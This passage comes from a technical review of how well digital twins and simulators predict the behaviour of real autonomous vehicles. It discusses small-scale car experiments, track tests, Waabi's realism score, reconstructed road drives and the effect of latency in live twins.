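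In the unfamiliar room the same weakness had the opposite effect. The real background and floor were new to the network, and the car left the road after about a third of the lap. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static, simplified scenery hid this change.

A more direct test of the modular system bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true obstacle positions, both in reality and in the twin. The real car then completed all 8 runs of the hard scenario, whereas it had failed 4 of 8 with its own sensing. The simulated car completed all 8 either way. The sensing program had detected obstacles too late on the real car, but it received cleaner data in the simulator. With the true positions, the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m.

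This fall occurred because the real car stopped failing, not because the twin became more accurate. With its own sensing, the real car completed 62% of the lap on average, so the failed runs ended after about a quarter of it. Part of the original 1.37 m therefore again came from comparing a short path with a complete one. The remaining 0.25 m is an upper estimate of what the twin's motion errors contribute in this scenario, because it also includes variation between real runs.

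A twin whose left-hand circles are little more than half the real size can still end up within 25 cm of the real path because the steering controller keeps correcting it. But the controller cannot respond to an obstacle that the sensing program has not yet found, so sensing error can outweigh dynamics error in a closed loop, even when the dynamics error is large in a replay. This result does not extend to predictions without feedback or to manoeuvres in which the tyres or the steering reach their limit.

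Motion may have contributed here too. The modular system failed 2 of 8 vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which combined simulated depth data with real motion, and none of the runs in full simulation. But these two failures happened in different places from the failures in the real runs, and a difference of 2 in 8 would arise by chance about half the time.

### What mixed reality repaired

Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts in all six rows of the table. In the modular system's hard scenario, the car also hit the same obstacle in the same place as in reality, although it left the lane at slightly different points. The paths still differed by 0.84 m. With only eight runs each, two systems that both fail four times could have quite different underlying failure rates.

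The blending itself introduces errors, which grow with distance. Lambertenghi and colleagues placed real and virtual obstacles at the same spot and measured how much their outlines overlapped in the camera image, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The overlap was 0.81 at 40 cm and 0.68 at 160 cm. With two obstacles side by side, it was 0.29 at 160 cm. For a single obstacle, the position error in the depth data rose from 3 cm at a distance of 40 cm to 12 cm at 160 cm. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the worst cases to lens distortion near the edge of the image.

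Mixed reality corrected the sensor input but did not improve the twin's motion model. It is best understood as a safer real test, in which a car can drive into an obstacle without damage. Each run still needs the car, the room and the full time of the drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend full simulation for early, broad testing, vehicle-in-the-loop runs for tuning the controls, and mixed reality for checking perception.

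### Other paired tests with small cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, an earlier Donkey Car study, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found that agreement in one quantity can hide disagreement in another. They drove a 1:16 car and its twin around an 11 m track with three camera networks, training each network once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones. This avoided the problem of unfamiliar images, but it meant that the twin and the real car ran separately trained versions of each network rather than identical software.

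Over 50 laps, the distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between the real and simulated cars. The distributions of lane position did differ for all three networks, by amounts ranging from negligible to large. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is caused by noisier images and by a delay between the network's output and the car's mechanical response, which the simulator lacks. Like a speed distribution, a distribution of steering angles also ignores the order of the values.

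Without a motion-capture system, they used another neural network to estimate the car's position from its onboard camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. That is nearly 60 times the error in Lambertenghi and colleagues' check. Noise in these estimates makes a path look rougher, so some of the real path's extra roughness may come from the measurement.

Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. For each combination, each network drove one lap in reality and one in the twin. The outcomes were equally severe in 58% of the 285 cases, worse in reality in 27% and worse in the twin in 15%. In 36 cases with adversarial images, which contain a small pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way, the real outcome was never worse than the simulated one.

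In 86 tests, the car completed its simulated lap without leaving the road, but in 25 of these (29%) the real car left it. The network's uncertainty in the simulator helped to find these false passes. Repeating on the real track only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25. Because each case had only one lap, however, the researchers cannot separate errors of the twin from chance differences between runs. They recommend using several different simulators side by side, an approach since tried under the name "digital siblings".

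A twin can match real lap times better when its position estimates are imperfect, as the real car's are. Brunner and colleagues, who tested a new vehicle model on a go-kart, also drove a 1:10 car on three tracks. When they simulated the complete software, including the program that estimates the car's position from lidar data, lap times in the twin differed from the real ones by 0.02 to 0.06 s. When they gave the controller the exact simulated position instead, the differences grew to 0.17–0.28 s. The go-kart showed the opposite effect, so this is not a general rule.

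Other groups paired a small car with a twin but published few comparable results. After their figure-eight comparison, Zhang and colleagues put a virtual car on the track with the real one, and the real car braked for it. This shows that the two can interact, but it does not measure how accurate the virtual car's motion is.

In *Development of an Application Framework for Digital Twin-Driven Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, Sarantinoudis (2025) manually drove a 1:10 scale car through an obstacle course and repeated the route in the simulator Gazebo. He compared camera pictures, lidar scans and maps side by side, without calculating a path error, and judged the model good enough for initial testing but not a replacement for physical tests. The car and its simulation exchanged no live data, so the simulation was a digital model by Kritzinger's definition. In a larger test along the corridors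 of a university building, he found the sensor data harder to reproduce.

### Cheap repetition against doubtful transfer

Small cars have practical advantages. Stocco and colleagues put the cost of the car and track at about $500. Researchers can repeat a crash as often as they like, and motion capture gives the car's true position to within about a millimetre. They can also swap out the pictures, the motion or the obstacle detection separately to trace a failure to its cause, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. Even so, more than 20 hours of real driving gave them only three to eight runs per scenario.

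The cars are also slow. Sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is the speed and R the radius of the turn. At 1 m/s on a circle of 1.14 m radius, it is 0.9 m/s², well below the acceleration in the gentlest circle test that Aertssen and colleagues ran with their Nissan Leaf. The tyre effects behind the Leaf's largest errors barely occur in these conditions. The room limits the speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues chose their highest throttle setting to keep the car within the area the cameras covered, and Zhang and colleagues name the size of their 7 by 3 m laboratory as their main limitation.

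Driving faster would solve only part of the problem, because a small car cannot match a large one in every respect at once. A 1:16 car taking a bend with a sixteenth of the full-size radius must drive at a quarter of the full-size speed to reach the same sideways acceleration. It then gets through the bend in a quarter of the time, so during a 50 ms delay it travels as far, relative to its size, as the full-size car does in 200 ms. If it drives slowly enough for the timing to match, its sideways acceleration is only a sixteenth of the full-size value.

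Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their tracks were simple and that the effects of suspension and mass were missing, and say that their simulator's plain graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different magnitude, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. In their later survey of 235 studies, they found only 9 that used small vehicles or robots, compared with 76 that used full-size vehicles. They caution that small-scale physical tests alone do not show that results transfer to full size.

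Testing the transfer would require the same paired experiment at both sizes. Brunner and colleagues came close to this by driving the 1:10 car and the half-size go-kart on the same track with the same driving software, and modelling both with the same method. The largest deviation from the planned line differed between reality and twin by 2 cm for the small car and 73 cm for the go-kart. The vehicles carried different sensors, so size may not be the only reason. Still, testing only the small car would have led to a large underestimate of the go-kart's error.

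## Full-size vehicles: track tests and replayed road drives

A paired test takes far more work with a full-size car than with a model car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, report that eight people needed half a day to set up a single scenario on a closed track, and another half day to drive it about 25 times. Researchers get more out of each real drive in two ways. In the first, they search for revealing scenarios in simulation and repeat only those on a track. In the second, they rebuild a past road drive as a twin and have the same software repeat the drive in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues call work in this direction "real2sim".

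### Simulated scenarios repeated on a track

Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running a January 2019 version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. The car's failure rate is only of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful because they published every run's result. Their twin copied part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built it once, from lidar, camera and position data, and it received no live data from the car.

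In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops in the road, then walks on. Three things vary: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stop. A program drew 1,294 combinations, ran Apollo in the twin for each, and marked a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.

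From these results, Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases: two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three safe cases close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). On the track, a dummy on a motorised platform stood in for the pedestrian.

| Case | Smallest distance in the twin | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
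| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that the twin had marked unsafe, five were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision, and three were false alarms. Of the 15 runs of cases marked safe, 14 were safe and one was a false pass. If simulated and real results were unrelated, agreement at least this close would occur in about 1% of experiments. That figure assumes independent runs, but runs of the same case are not fully independent.

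The false-pass rate is much less certain. There was one false pass in 15 runs, so the true rate for such cases could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen because they were close to unsafe ones, so the rate does not apply to the scenario as a whole. The track equipment also limited the choice of cases, because it could not easily reproduce a second group of simulated failures in which the pedestrian set off late.

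The twin predicted distance poorly. The smallest distance on the track differed from the simulated one by 2.3 m on average, almost as much as the 2.5 m limit. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car and dummy stayed further apart than in the twin, so its errors were mostly on the cautious side. The dangerous exception was M3, which had 3.35 m to spare in the twin but came to a near miss in one track run.

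Part of the difference comes from the track test, where the platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues read the actual timing from the recordings of four runs with accurate position logs and re-simulated each run five times. Dynamic time warping, which pairs up moments in two recordings, gave an average distance of 0.9 to 1.4 m between the real path and its simulations, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 m among the simulations themselves.

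They also used the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths and treats a one-second shift as equal to a one-metre gap. The distance between the real path and its copies ranged from 5 to 11. A small enough bound on this distance would let engineers apply a safety proof for the twin to the real car, but the measured values were far too large.

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope incorrectly. Apollo would not start from the recorded position in the twin, so the researchers moved the car slightly. The simulator is deterministic, so the differences among the copies came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

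Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs in a visualisation tool and attributed four to Apollo's planning, mostly because it switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and passing in front. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the run with the collision it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The switching may explain why M2 produced distances from 3 to 14 m.

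Racing gives a cleaner comparison because the simulation doesn't have to match the timing of pedestrians. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* compares closed-loop simulation of a race car from the Technical University of Munich with recordings of real runs, using the same driving software in the same configuration. At Monza, modeling the track in three dimensions brought the simulation closer to the recordings, although the slopes and banking there are slight. The same comparison was not possible for Autoware, which the simulator also supports, because real recordings were available only for the team's own software, and a recorded drive is a valid reference only for the software that drove it.

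### Waabi's realism score

The best-known result from rebuilt road drives is a company's own. On 11 March 2025, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, announced that Waabi World, the simulator of the truck developer Waabi, had reached a realism score of 99.7%. Urtasun is Waabi's founder and chief executive. The method works as follows:

1. A real truck drives on the road and records its sensor data.
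2. Engineers rebuild the scene as a digital twin, including the other road users and their movements, the weather, the light and the road surface.
3. The simulator starts from this twin, and the same release of the driving software takes control of a virtual truck.
4. The run continues in closed loop for some tens of seconds. The software receives simulated sensor data and steers, accelerates or brakes, the simulator moves the virtual truck, and the other road users react to it.
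5. Engineers compare the virtual truck's trajectory with the real one.

The score is then

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun argues that pairing runs this way is better than comparing distributions of speeds or braking events, because two systems can brake hard equally often for different reasons. In her example, the simulated truck brakes because it falsely detects pedestrians in a crowded scene, and the real one because it falsely detects pieces of tyre on a motorway. Although the distributions match, the simulator would mislead engineers about which fault to repair. A paired comparison would reveal the difference, provided that results are shown for each scenario.

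The announcement does not define "relative distance", give the number of scenarios or explain how Waabi chose them. *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, an article carried by TTNews, gives some details. Waabi cuts its recordings into snippets of about 20 s and runs many thousands of them, including lane changes, hard braking and oncoming traffic. Urtasun explained the 99.7% figure by saying that for every 30 m a truck advances at 30 m/s, the simulator predicts positions to within 10 cm.

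Ten centimetres in 30 m is 0.33%, so "relative distance" probably means the position error divided by the distance driven. The errors in metres in the next table are also inferences and assume a steady 30 m/s. The scores are for the five manoeuvres that Waabi showed.

| Manoeuvre | Score | Error after 10 s | Error after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane for a vehicle on the shoulder, then returns | 99.8% | 0.6 m | 1.2 m |
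| Lets other vehicles merge | 99.7% | 0.9 m | 1.8 m |
| Changes lane to take an exit | 99.3% | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Changes lane for merging traffic | 99.3% | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Changes lane around a slow truck, then returns | 99.0% | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |

The overall score of 99.7% corresponds to an error of 0.9 m after 10 s. If Waabi instead divides the average error over a snippet by the whole distance driven in it, the same score means an average error of 1.8 m over 20 s and a larger one at the end, 3.6 m if it grows steadily. The five manoeuvres average 99.4%, so their relative error is nearly twice the overall one. The full set therefore probably contains many drives that are easier to match, such as steady driving in one lane.

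Even on the less favourable reading, this would be a close match for a closed-loop run of a heavy truck. But the score is relative to the distance travelled, so the same error gives a higher score at motorway speeds. A constant speed difference of 0.09 m/s produces an error of 1.8 m after 20 s, which gives a score of 99.7% at 30 m/s and 99.1% at 10 m/s. Two runs of the same software also tend to agree on a motorway, because both trucks try to hold the same set speed in the middle of the same lane.

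The score also depends on when in the snippet an error occurs. Suppose a real truck at 30 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² during the last 2 s of a 20 s snippet, and its twin does not brake. At the end, the twin is 6 m further on and 6 m/s faster, which could decide whether there is a crash. Dividing the error at each moment by the distance driven so far and averaging gives a score of 99.96%. If the same braking starts halfway through the snippet and the real truck then holds its lower speed, the score is about 97.4%.

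Averaging over snippets can also hide large errors. If 99 out of 100 snippets score 99.8% and one scores 90%, the average is still 99.7%, even though the twin would be tens of metres from the real truck in the bad snippet. Urtasun's own argument against distributions applies here, since an engineer wants to know which situations the simulator gets wrong. The direction of the error also matters. A truck 2.6 m wide has roughly half a metre to spare on each side of an American motorway lane, so a sideways error of 0.9 m would put it over the line, while the same error along the road would be only 0.03 s of driving.

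In the TTNews article, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of the self-driving company Wayve, called a 99.7% trajectory match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) repeated the figure nearly a year later and attributed it to Waabi's own testing method. It also reported that other companies do not publish similar measurements, though Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date.

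Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models was "the ultimate in hubris". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth was. These objections apply only partly to the paired test, which compares the simulation with a real drive, but they are much harder to answer for scenarios without a recording. According to Tech Brew, Waabi's simulator also uses generative AI to create situations that may never have happened on a road, and a score from recorded drives does not directly measure the simulator's accuracy in those situations.

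Urtasun told TTNews that simulation would be a very important part of the safety evidence Waabi gives regulators, but not the only part. At the time, Waabi planned to remove the human from the cab later in 2025. In September 2026, its chief operating officer expected deployment across the southern United States by 2027, once the truck maker Volvo had completed its technical validation (Nichols, 2026, *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*).

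### Streets and junctions rebuilt by researchers

Academic rebuilds are much smaller, but their published detail makes it possible to see what each comparison tests.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to Waabi's. The researchers drove a converted Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars on the roadway. A neural network steered using the camera images, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street and the parked cars from the recording in the simulator CARLA and let the same network drive there. The network received either CARLA's ordinary graphics or images made by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs.

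The real car completed the street in all three runs. With ordinary graphics, the network failed all three runs about a fifth of the way along the street, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. With the reconstructed pictures, it completed all three. Three runs per condition are too few to support a strong statistical conclusion, but the result is consistent with the small-car experiments, in which simulated pictures also caused a camera network to fail on a track that it completed in reality.

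The simulated car finished the street but did not follow the real car's path. The Fréchet distance between the two paths was 2.22 m, and 67% of the simulated positions lay outside the study's own driving corridor, by half a metre on average. The simulated car's steering was also about a quarter less jerky than the real car's. Jannussi and colleagues do not report how far apart the three real runs were, and the experiment does not separate errors in the images from errors in CARLA's motion model. Because a controller held the speed constant, the experiment hardly tests errors in the car's position along the road.

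Jiang, Song and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller number in *RealEngine*, from a different kind of comparison. They rebuilt scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark and gave two driving programs either the real sensor data or the rendered equivalent. They then gave each planned trajectory a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The gap between real and rendered input was 0.98% for one program and 1.07% for the other, which they take as support for using their simulator in closed-loop tests.

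The test measures whether the rendered pictures and lidar data lead to similar plans. The programs only proposed trajectories, which no car drove, so that 1% is not an error in a driven path. Two quite different plans can also earn the same score, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. The researchers kept only sequences with a score above zero. Because a planned collision or departure from the road can reduce the score to zero, the comparison omits the failures that a safety engineer would most want to check. The simulator's vehicle model ignores tyre behaviour, suspension and changes in road grip, and the 1% does not measure the resulting error.

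*DriveE2E* describes a digital twin of 15 urban intersections in Beijing, with 800 scenes selected from more than 100 hours of roadside video. It estimates that the twin's lane layout is 91% similar to satellite images and its surrounding buildings 50%. In each scene, driving software replaces one of the recorded vehicles. The original vehicle was not running that software, so there is no real trajectory to compare with the simulated one. Researchers can therefore use the twin to find which of several programs copes best with a scene, but not whether a program would behave the same way at the real intersection.

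The twin's creators did not attempt a controlled test with a real car. They point out that traffic at a real intersection never repeats itself, that controlling it artificially would endanger other people, and that a program moved from the simulator to a car has to deal with different sensors and controls. They did test one component, a vehicle detector, on real data. After training on pictures from the twin, it scored 0.632 on the twin's pictures and 0.129 on nuScenes, a dataset from real cars. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on that dataset. They attribute the drop mainly to differences between sensors, which also occur between two real datasets.

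*DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a twin of an 18 km route with urban, suburban and motorway sections, and recordings of real drives on it, with positions accurate to about 1 cm. In replay mode, which is useful for comparing sensor data, the simulator places every vehicle at its recorded position ten times a second and bypasses the physics. Because the simulated path is copied from the recording, its near-exact match with the real one is not evidence of predictive accuracy. A second mode lets driving software control the car with physics switched on. The published benchmarks cover only object detection on real recordings, so the accuracy of a predicted path in this twin remains unmeasured.

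### When the vehicle leaves the recorded path

In a replayed road drive, the recorded traffic remains plausible as long as the virtual vehicle stays close to the real one's trajectory. If the virtual vehicle brakes earlier or changes lane later than the real one did, the other drivers would have acted differently, in ways the recording does not show.

Replaying other vehicles' recorded movements regardless of what the software-driven vehicle does can produce collisions that a real driver would have avoided. Suppose a car follows a truck at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m. Neither brakes in the recording, but in the twin the software brakes the truck at 3 m/s². The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the truck after about 4.5 s. A real driver who braked equally hard one second after the truck would have stopped 5 m behind it.

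*DriveE2E* illustrates three failures of one driving program in replayed traffic, all ending in collisions. In one, the program accelerated too slowly on a straight road and the vehicle behind hit its car. In the others, it was too cautious, once in a left turn and once when competing for a lane. Some of these may be real faults, since a needlessly slow car is a hazard. But the recorded vehicles could not brake for the car, so the twin cannot show how many of the collisions would have happened on a real road.

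Simulated drivers who react solve this problem, but their reactions are themselves predictions, and a paired test checks them only where the virtual vehicle did roughly what the real one did. In the interactive mode of Rößle and colleagues' twin, CARLA's built-in autopilot steers the other vehicles along their recorded paths and handles yielding and following. Waabi's simulator also lets other road users react. *DriveE2E* rejects reactive models for now because they can become unstable in dense intersections and because there are no robust criteria for judging whether their reactions are realistic.

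A twin can therefore get a high path score even if it models other drivers poorly. If the virtual truck in a paired run stays within a metre of the recorded path, the drivers around it have no reason to behave differently, so even a model that only replays the recording would look perfect. Testing reactions requires situations where the vehicle acts differently from the recording and people's responses are known, such as repeated encounters with human drivers on a test track.

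The reconstructed surroundings also become less accurate away from the recorded path. Jiang and colleagues report that their reconstructed camera images become much worse when the viewpoint moves 3 m to the left or right, about one lane. They repair the scene with a video-generation model, which fills in plausible detail that the cameras never recorded. This kind of twin is therefore less accurate on the paths an evasive manoeuvre would take than on the path the real car drove.

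A car's recording also lacks anything hidden from its sensors, such as a cyclist behind a bus. That cyclist might matter in the twin if the virtual car arrives a second later. *DriveE2E* avoids much of this problem by recording from elevated roadside cameras. Removing the road users that the car's own cameras could not see raised one program's driving score from 62.3 to 65.9 and lowered another's from 48.5 to 46.7. *DriveE2E* concludes that incomplete traffic generally makes the test easier.

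### From ordinary drives to near-crashes

Recorded drives contain very few emergencies. Urtasun estimates that life-threatening accidents occur about once in 10 million miles of human driving, and says this is why road testing alone cannot prove a truck safe. This rarity also limits how well recorded drives can validate the simulator. Ten thousand 20 s snippets at 30 m/s cover 6,000 km (about 3,700 miles), so covering 10 million miles would take about 27 million snippets.

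Near-crashes are more common than crashes, and Waabi's set includes hard braking, but the company has given no separate score for it. None of the five manoeuvres it showed is an emergency stop or a swerve. An average from ordinary motorway driving is a weak guide to accuracy in emergencies like these, because they combine tyres near their grip limit, brakes or steering already fully applied, and a sudden choice between two manoeuvres, all known causes of large errors.

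Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) point out that driving simulators trained only on recordings of expert drivers struggle to represent hazardous or inexpert behaviour, because their training data rarely contain any. Such a simulator can reproduce a calm drive very well but generate an unrealistic result when the virtual car heads for a collision.

Engineers can insert hazards into a rebuilt scene, such as a car that brakes suddenly or cuts in. Jiang and colleagues tested four driving programs in 21 such cases, and the best program avoided an at-fault collision in 12. There were no matching real drives for comparison, so the results cannot show whether that program would have failed in the same nine cases on a road.

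Tests on a closed track can supply that counterpart. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes mixed-reality runs in which a real truck on a track can brake or swerve in response to a simulated aggressive driver. To test a motion model, engineers can also run the same encounter fully in simulation and compare the two trajectories.

Fremont and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale with a dummy pedestrian. They re-simulated four track runs, one of which ended in a collision. The simulated copies of the collision run were on average 1.4 m from the real path, against 0.9 to 1.1 m for the other three runs, and they also differed more from one another. With only one collision, this may be chance, but a set of ordinary road drives cannot provide such a comparison.

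## Twins that run while the vehicle drives

In the track tests and rebuilt road drives, the simulation ran before or after the real drive, so it could take as long as it needed. A live twin runs during the drive and has to finish each prediction before the moment it predicts, so its accuracy also depends on how fast it computes and communicates.

### One cycle of a live twin

Pegurri, Habu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Networks Before They Happen*, ran a live twin on a street on a Tokyo university campus. A small electric car and a motorised cart stood still and exchanged data over a 60 GHz radio link, which any large object between them interrupts. A minivan drove a set route that sometimes blocked the link, and the twin had to predict the signal strength half a second ahead:

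1. The vehicles measure their positions and the received signal strength, and send both to the twin with a time stamp.
2. The twin merges the new positions with its previous estimate, using a Kalman filter.
3. It moves the virtual minivan 500 ms into the future at constant velocity.
4. A simulator traces how radio waves would travel between the other two vehicles with the minivan in that place. Recent measurements correct any constant offset in the result.
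5. The twin sends a control message back, with which the network could, for example, reroute data before the link fails.

The program discards predictions that arrive too late. Other live twins follow the same cycle but send a warning to a pedestrian or driving commands to a car.

### How old data becomes position error

A position is already out of date when the twin receives it. At 25 m/s, a car moves 2.5 m in 100 ms, so a twin that displays a position reported 100 ms ago is 2.5 m off even without any modelling error. To correct for this, the twin must estimate the car's current position from the delayed data. If it assumes constant velocity, the remaining error comes only from the car's acceleration and equals ½·a·τ², where a is the acceleration and τ is the age of the data.

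| Age of the data | Error of the last reported position, steady 25 m/s | Error after constant-velocity prediction, if the car began braking at 6 m/s² just after the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.25 m | 1 cm |
| 100 ms | 2.5 m | 3 cm |
| 250 ms | 6.3 m | 19 cm |
| 500 ms | 12.5 m | 75 cm |
| 1 s | 25 m | 3 m |

The delay also lengthens every prediction. To warn a driver 2 s ahead with data that is 0.25 s old, the twin has to predict 2.25 s from the last measurement. An error that grows with the square of time is then 27% larger than it would be without the delay.

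The correction depends on the age of each message, which the twin can calculate only if messages are time-stamped and clocks are synchronised. *AdaPTwin* (Makvandi, Hassan and Hossain, 2026) points out that a clock offset δ shifts the predicted position of a car at speed v by about v·δ along its heading. Unlike random measurement noise, this error has the same sign in every cycle, so averaging does not reduce it.

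Data also ages between updates. If messages take 50 ms to arrive and come every 100 ms, the age of the newest one varies between 50 and 150 ms. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that located people at a New York intersection by radio tags. With one person, it measured the position ten times a second, with an average error of 8 cm. With two, it had to reconnect to each in turn and measured only about once every three seconds. A constant-velocity model filled the gaps, and the average error rose to 22 cm.

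Several groups have measured how long each step takes. In Fu and colleagues' camera system, the server needed 7 to 14 ms to process a picture, depending on the size of its detection network. Retrieving the resulting message took 3 ms by cable, 7 ms by Wi-Fi, 39 ms by 5G and 46 ms by LTE, an older mobile standard. The LTE delay had a standard deviation of 15 ms. If the twin assumes a fixed delay, a deviation of that size causes a position error of about 38 cm at 25 m/s.

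When a twin controls a car, the actuators can add more delay than the network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, measured 29 ms for roadside sensing, 9 ms for transmission, 42 ms for the decision and another 100 ms until the car visibly responded. At 25 m/s, the car travels 4.5 m during the total delay of about 180 ms. The twin therefore has to plan from where the car will be when the command takes effect.

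These delays occur on working connections. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes a platform that links a real vehicle to a simulation. It reports latency under ideal conditions and leaves lost messages and varying delays to future work. At ten messages per second, each lost message adds another 100 ms to the age of the newest data.

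### Live tests with real vehicles

In the Tokyo radio test, which used real vehicles and measured signals, the average error in predicted signal strength was at most 1.01 dB, and 95% of the errors were below 3.05 dB. One decibel is a difference of about 26% in received power. Pegurri and colleagues do not report the error in the minivan's predicted position.

In a separate simulation, they studied the effect of position errors by shifting the minivan's true positions by small random amounts and recalculating the signal. They concentrated on the moments when the minivan began to block the link. By their formula, shifts of 3 to 5 cm produced an error of about 20 dB, a factor of 100 in power. With shifts about ten times as large, in about 75% of cases the simulator still gave the correct result for whether the link was blocked.

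The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The live figure is a plain average over a drive, including the easy stretches when the minivan was far from the link. The simulated figure is a root-mean-square error from the transition, when a few centimetres determine whether the edge of the vehicle blocks the link. A minivan that accelerates at only 0.4 m/s² is 5 cm from its constant-velocity prediction after 500 ms. The average over the drive is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the prediction is during the transition, when the network needs it.

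A more detailed radio simulation does not necessarily help. At the highest level of detail, the whole cycle took 250 ms on average, compared with about 16 ms for everything except the radio simulation. The prediction has to reach further ahead than the cycle takes, so more detail lengthens the prediction horizon and increases the position error.

Yu and colleagues tested a twin that drives the car. A roadside computer with a lidar sensor took control of a small electric car within 25 m of a campus intersection and coordinated it with a second, virtual car. In the comparison runs, the cars received the same roadside detections but planned their own motion. When a pedestrian stepped out of a blind spot, the car under roadside control stopped 8.5 m away on average, versus 3.2 m in the comparison runs. It took 12.1 s to pass through the intersection, versus 15.2 s.

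The roadside computer decided 32 ms faster, but even at 10 m/s a car covers only 32 cm in that time, and the stopping distance changed by more than 5 m. Most of the difference came from the controllers braking differently. The test is evidence that a real car can run in a closed loop with a roadside twin, but only one of the two coordinated cars was real, and the test did not measure how accurately the twin predicted the car's path.

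### A virtual car beside the real one

The live link also lets engineers see the reality gap grow during a drive. *Low Fidelity Digital Twin for Automated Driving Systems* (Vlasak, Klapálek and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple simulator that shows two virtual cars, a shadow and a twin. The program places the shadow at the real car's satellite position, while the twin receives the same commands as the real car and moves according to its own model. The growing distance between them is the error of an open-loop replay.

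If a control program works on the model but fails on the car, Vlasak and colleagues look for the fault on the real vehicle's side. For example, the program may send steering angles in degrees to a car that expects radians. If the program works on the car but fails on the model, one of the model's parameters is probably wrong, and its turning circle may be too small, for instance. Vlasak and colleagues recommend a simple check, which is to drive at 10 km/h and steer fully left for one second, then fully right for one second.

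This diagnosis is less clear when both cars complete the manoeuvre but end up half a metre apart. Vlasak and colleagues tested the simulator by replaying recorded positions and commands, but published no error figures. They contributed the procedure and a program that generates the virtual roads and cars from public map data.

Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, keep the two cars together instead of letting them drift apart. A learned driving program steers a virtual car that moves according to the kinematic bicycle model. The real car follows it, aiming for the place where the virtual car was one time step, or 0.1 s, earlier. Small errors along the road change the real car's acceleration. Larger errors change the virtual car:

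- If the real car falls more than two steps behind, the virtual car skips its next step and waits.
- If the real car overtakes the virtual one, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

In a closed test area, a real vehicle followed a virtual car along a 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s. The error along the road, measured from the vehicle's intended position behind the virtual car, averaged 6.8 cm and reached at most 50 cm. The lateral error averaged 2.9 cm and reached at most 18.5 cm. The largest errors occurred as the car set off.

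These centimetre figures measure how well a controller follows a moving target that sometimes waits for the real car. The real car was steered towards the virtual path, so the test does not show whether the bicycle model would have predicted its motion under the same commands. Steinecker and colleagues also had the program plan 4 s ahead, but did not compare those plans with the actual drive. They expect the method to fail when the two cars' dynamics differ strongly, as in a drift, and suggest restarting the alignment if the lateral error exceeds a threshold.

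### Predicting the surrounding traffic

A roadside twin also has to predict the paths of vehicles whose commands it does not receive. It has only their past positions, so researchers compare simple extrapolation with learned predictors.

AdaPTwin uses predicted vehicle positions to choose which roadside antenna and radio beam should serve each vehicle one second later. Makvandi and colleagues compared a Transformer, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), and a constant-velocity Kalman filter as predictors. They trained the two networks on drone recordings of real traffic in Tianjin and tested all three predictors on recordings from an intersection in Chongqing that was not in the training data.

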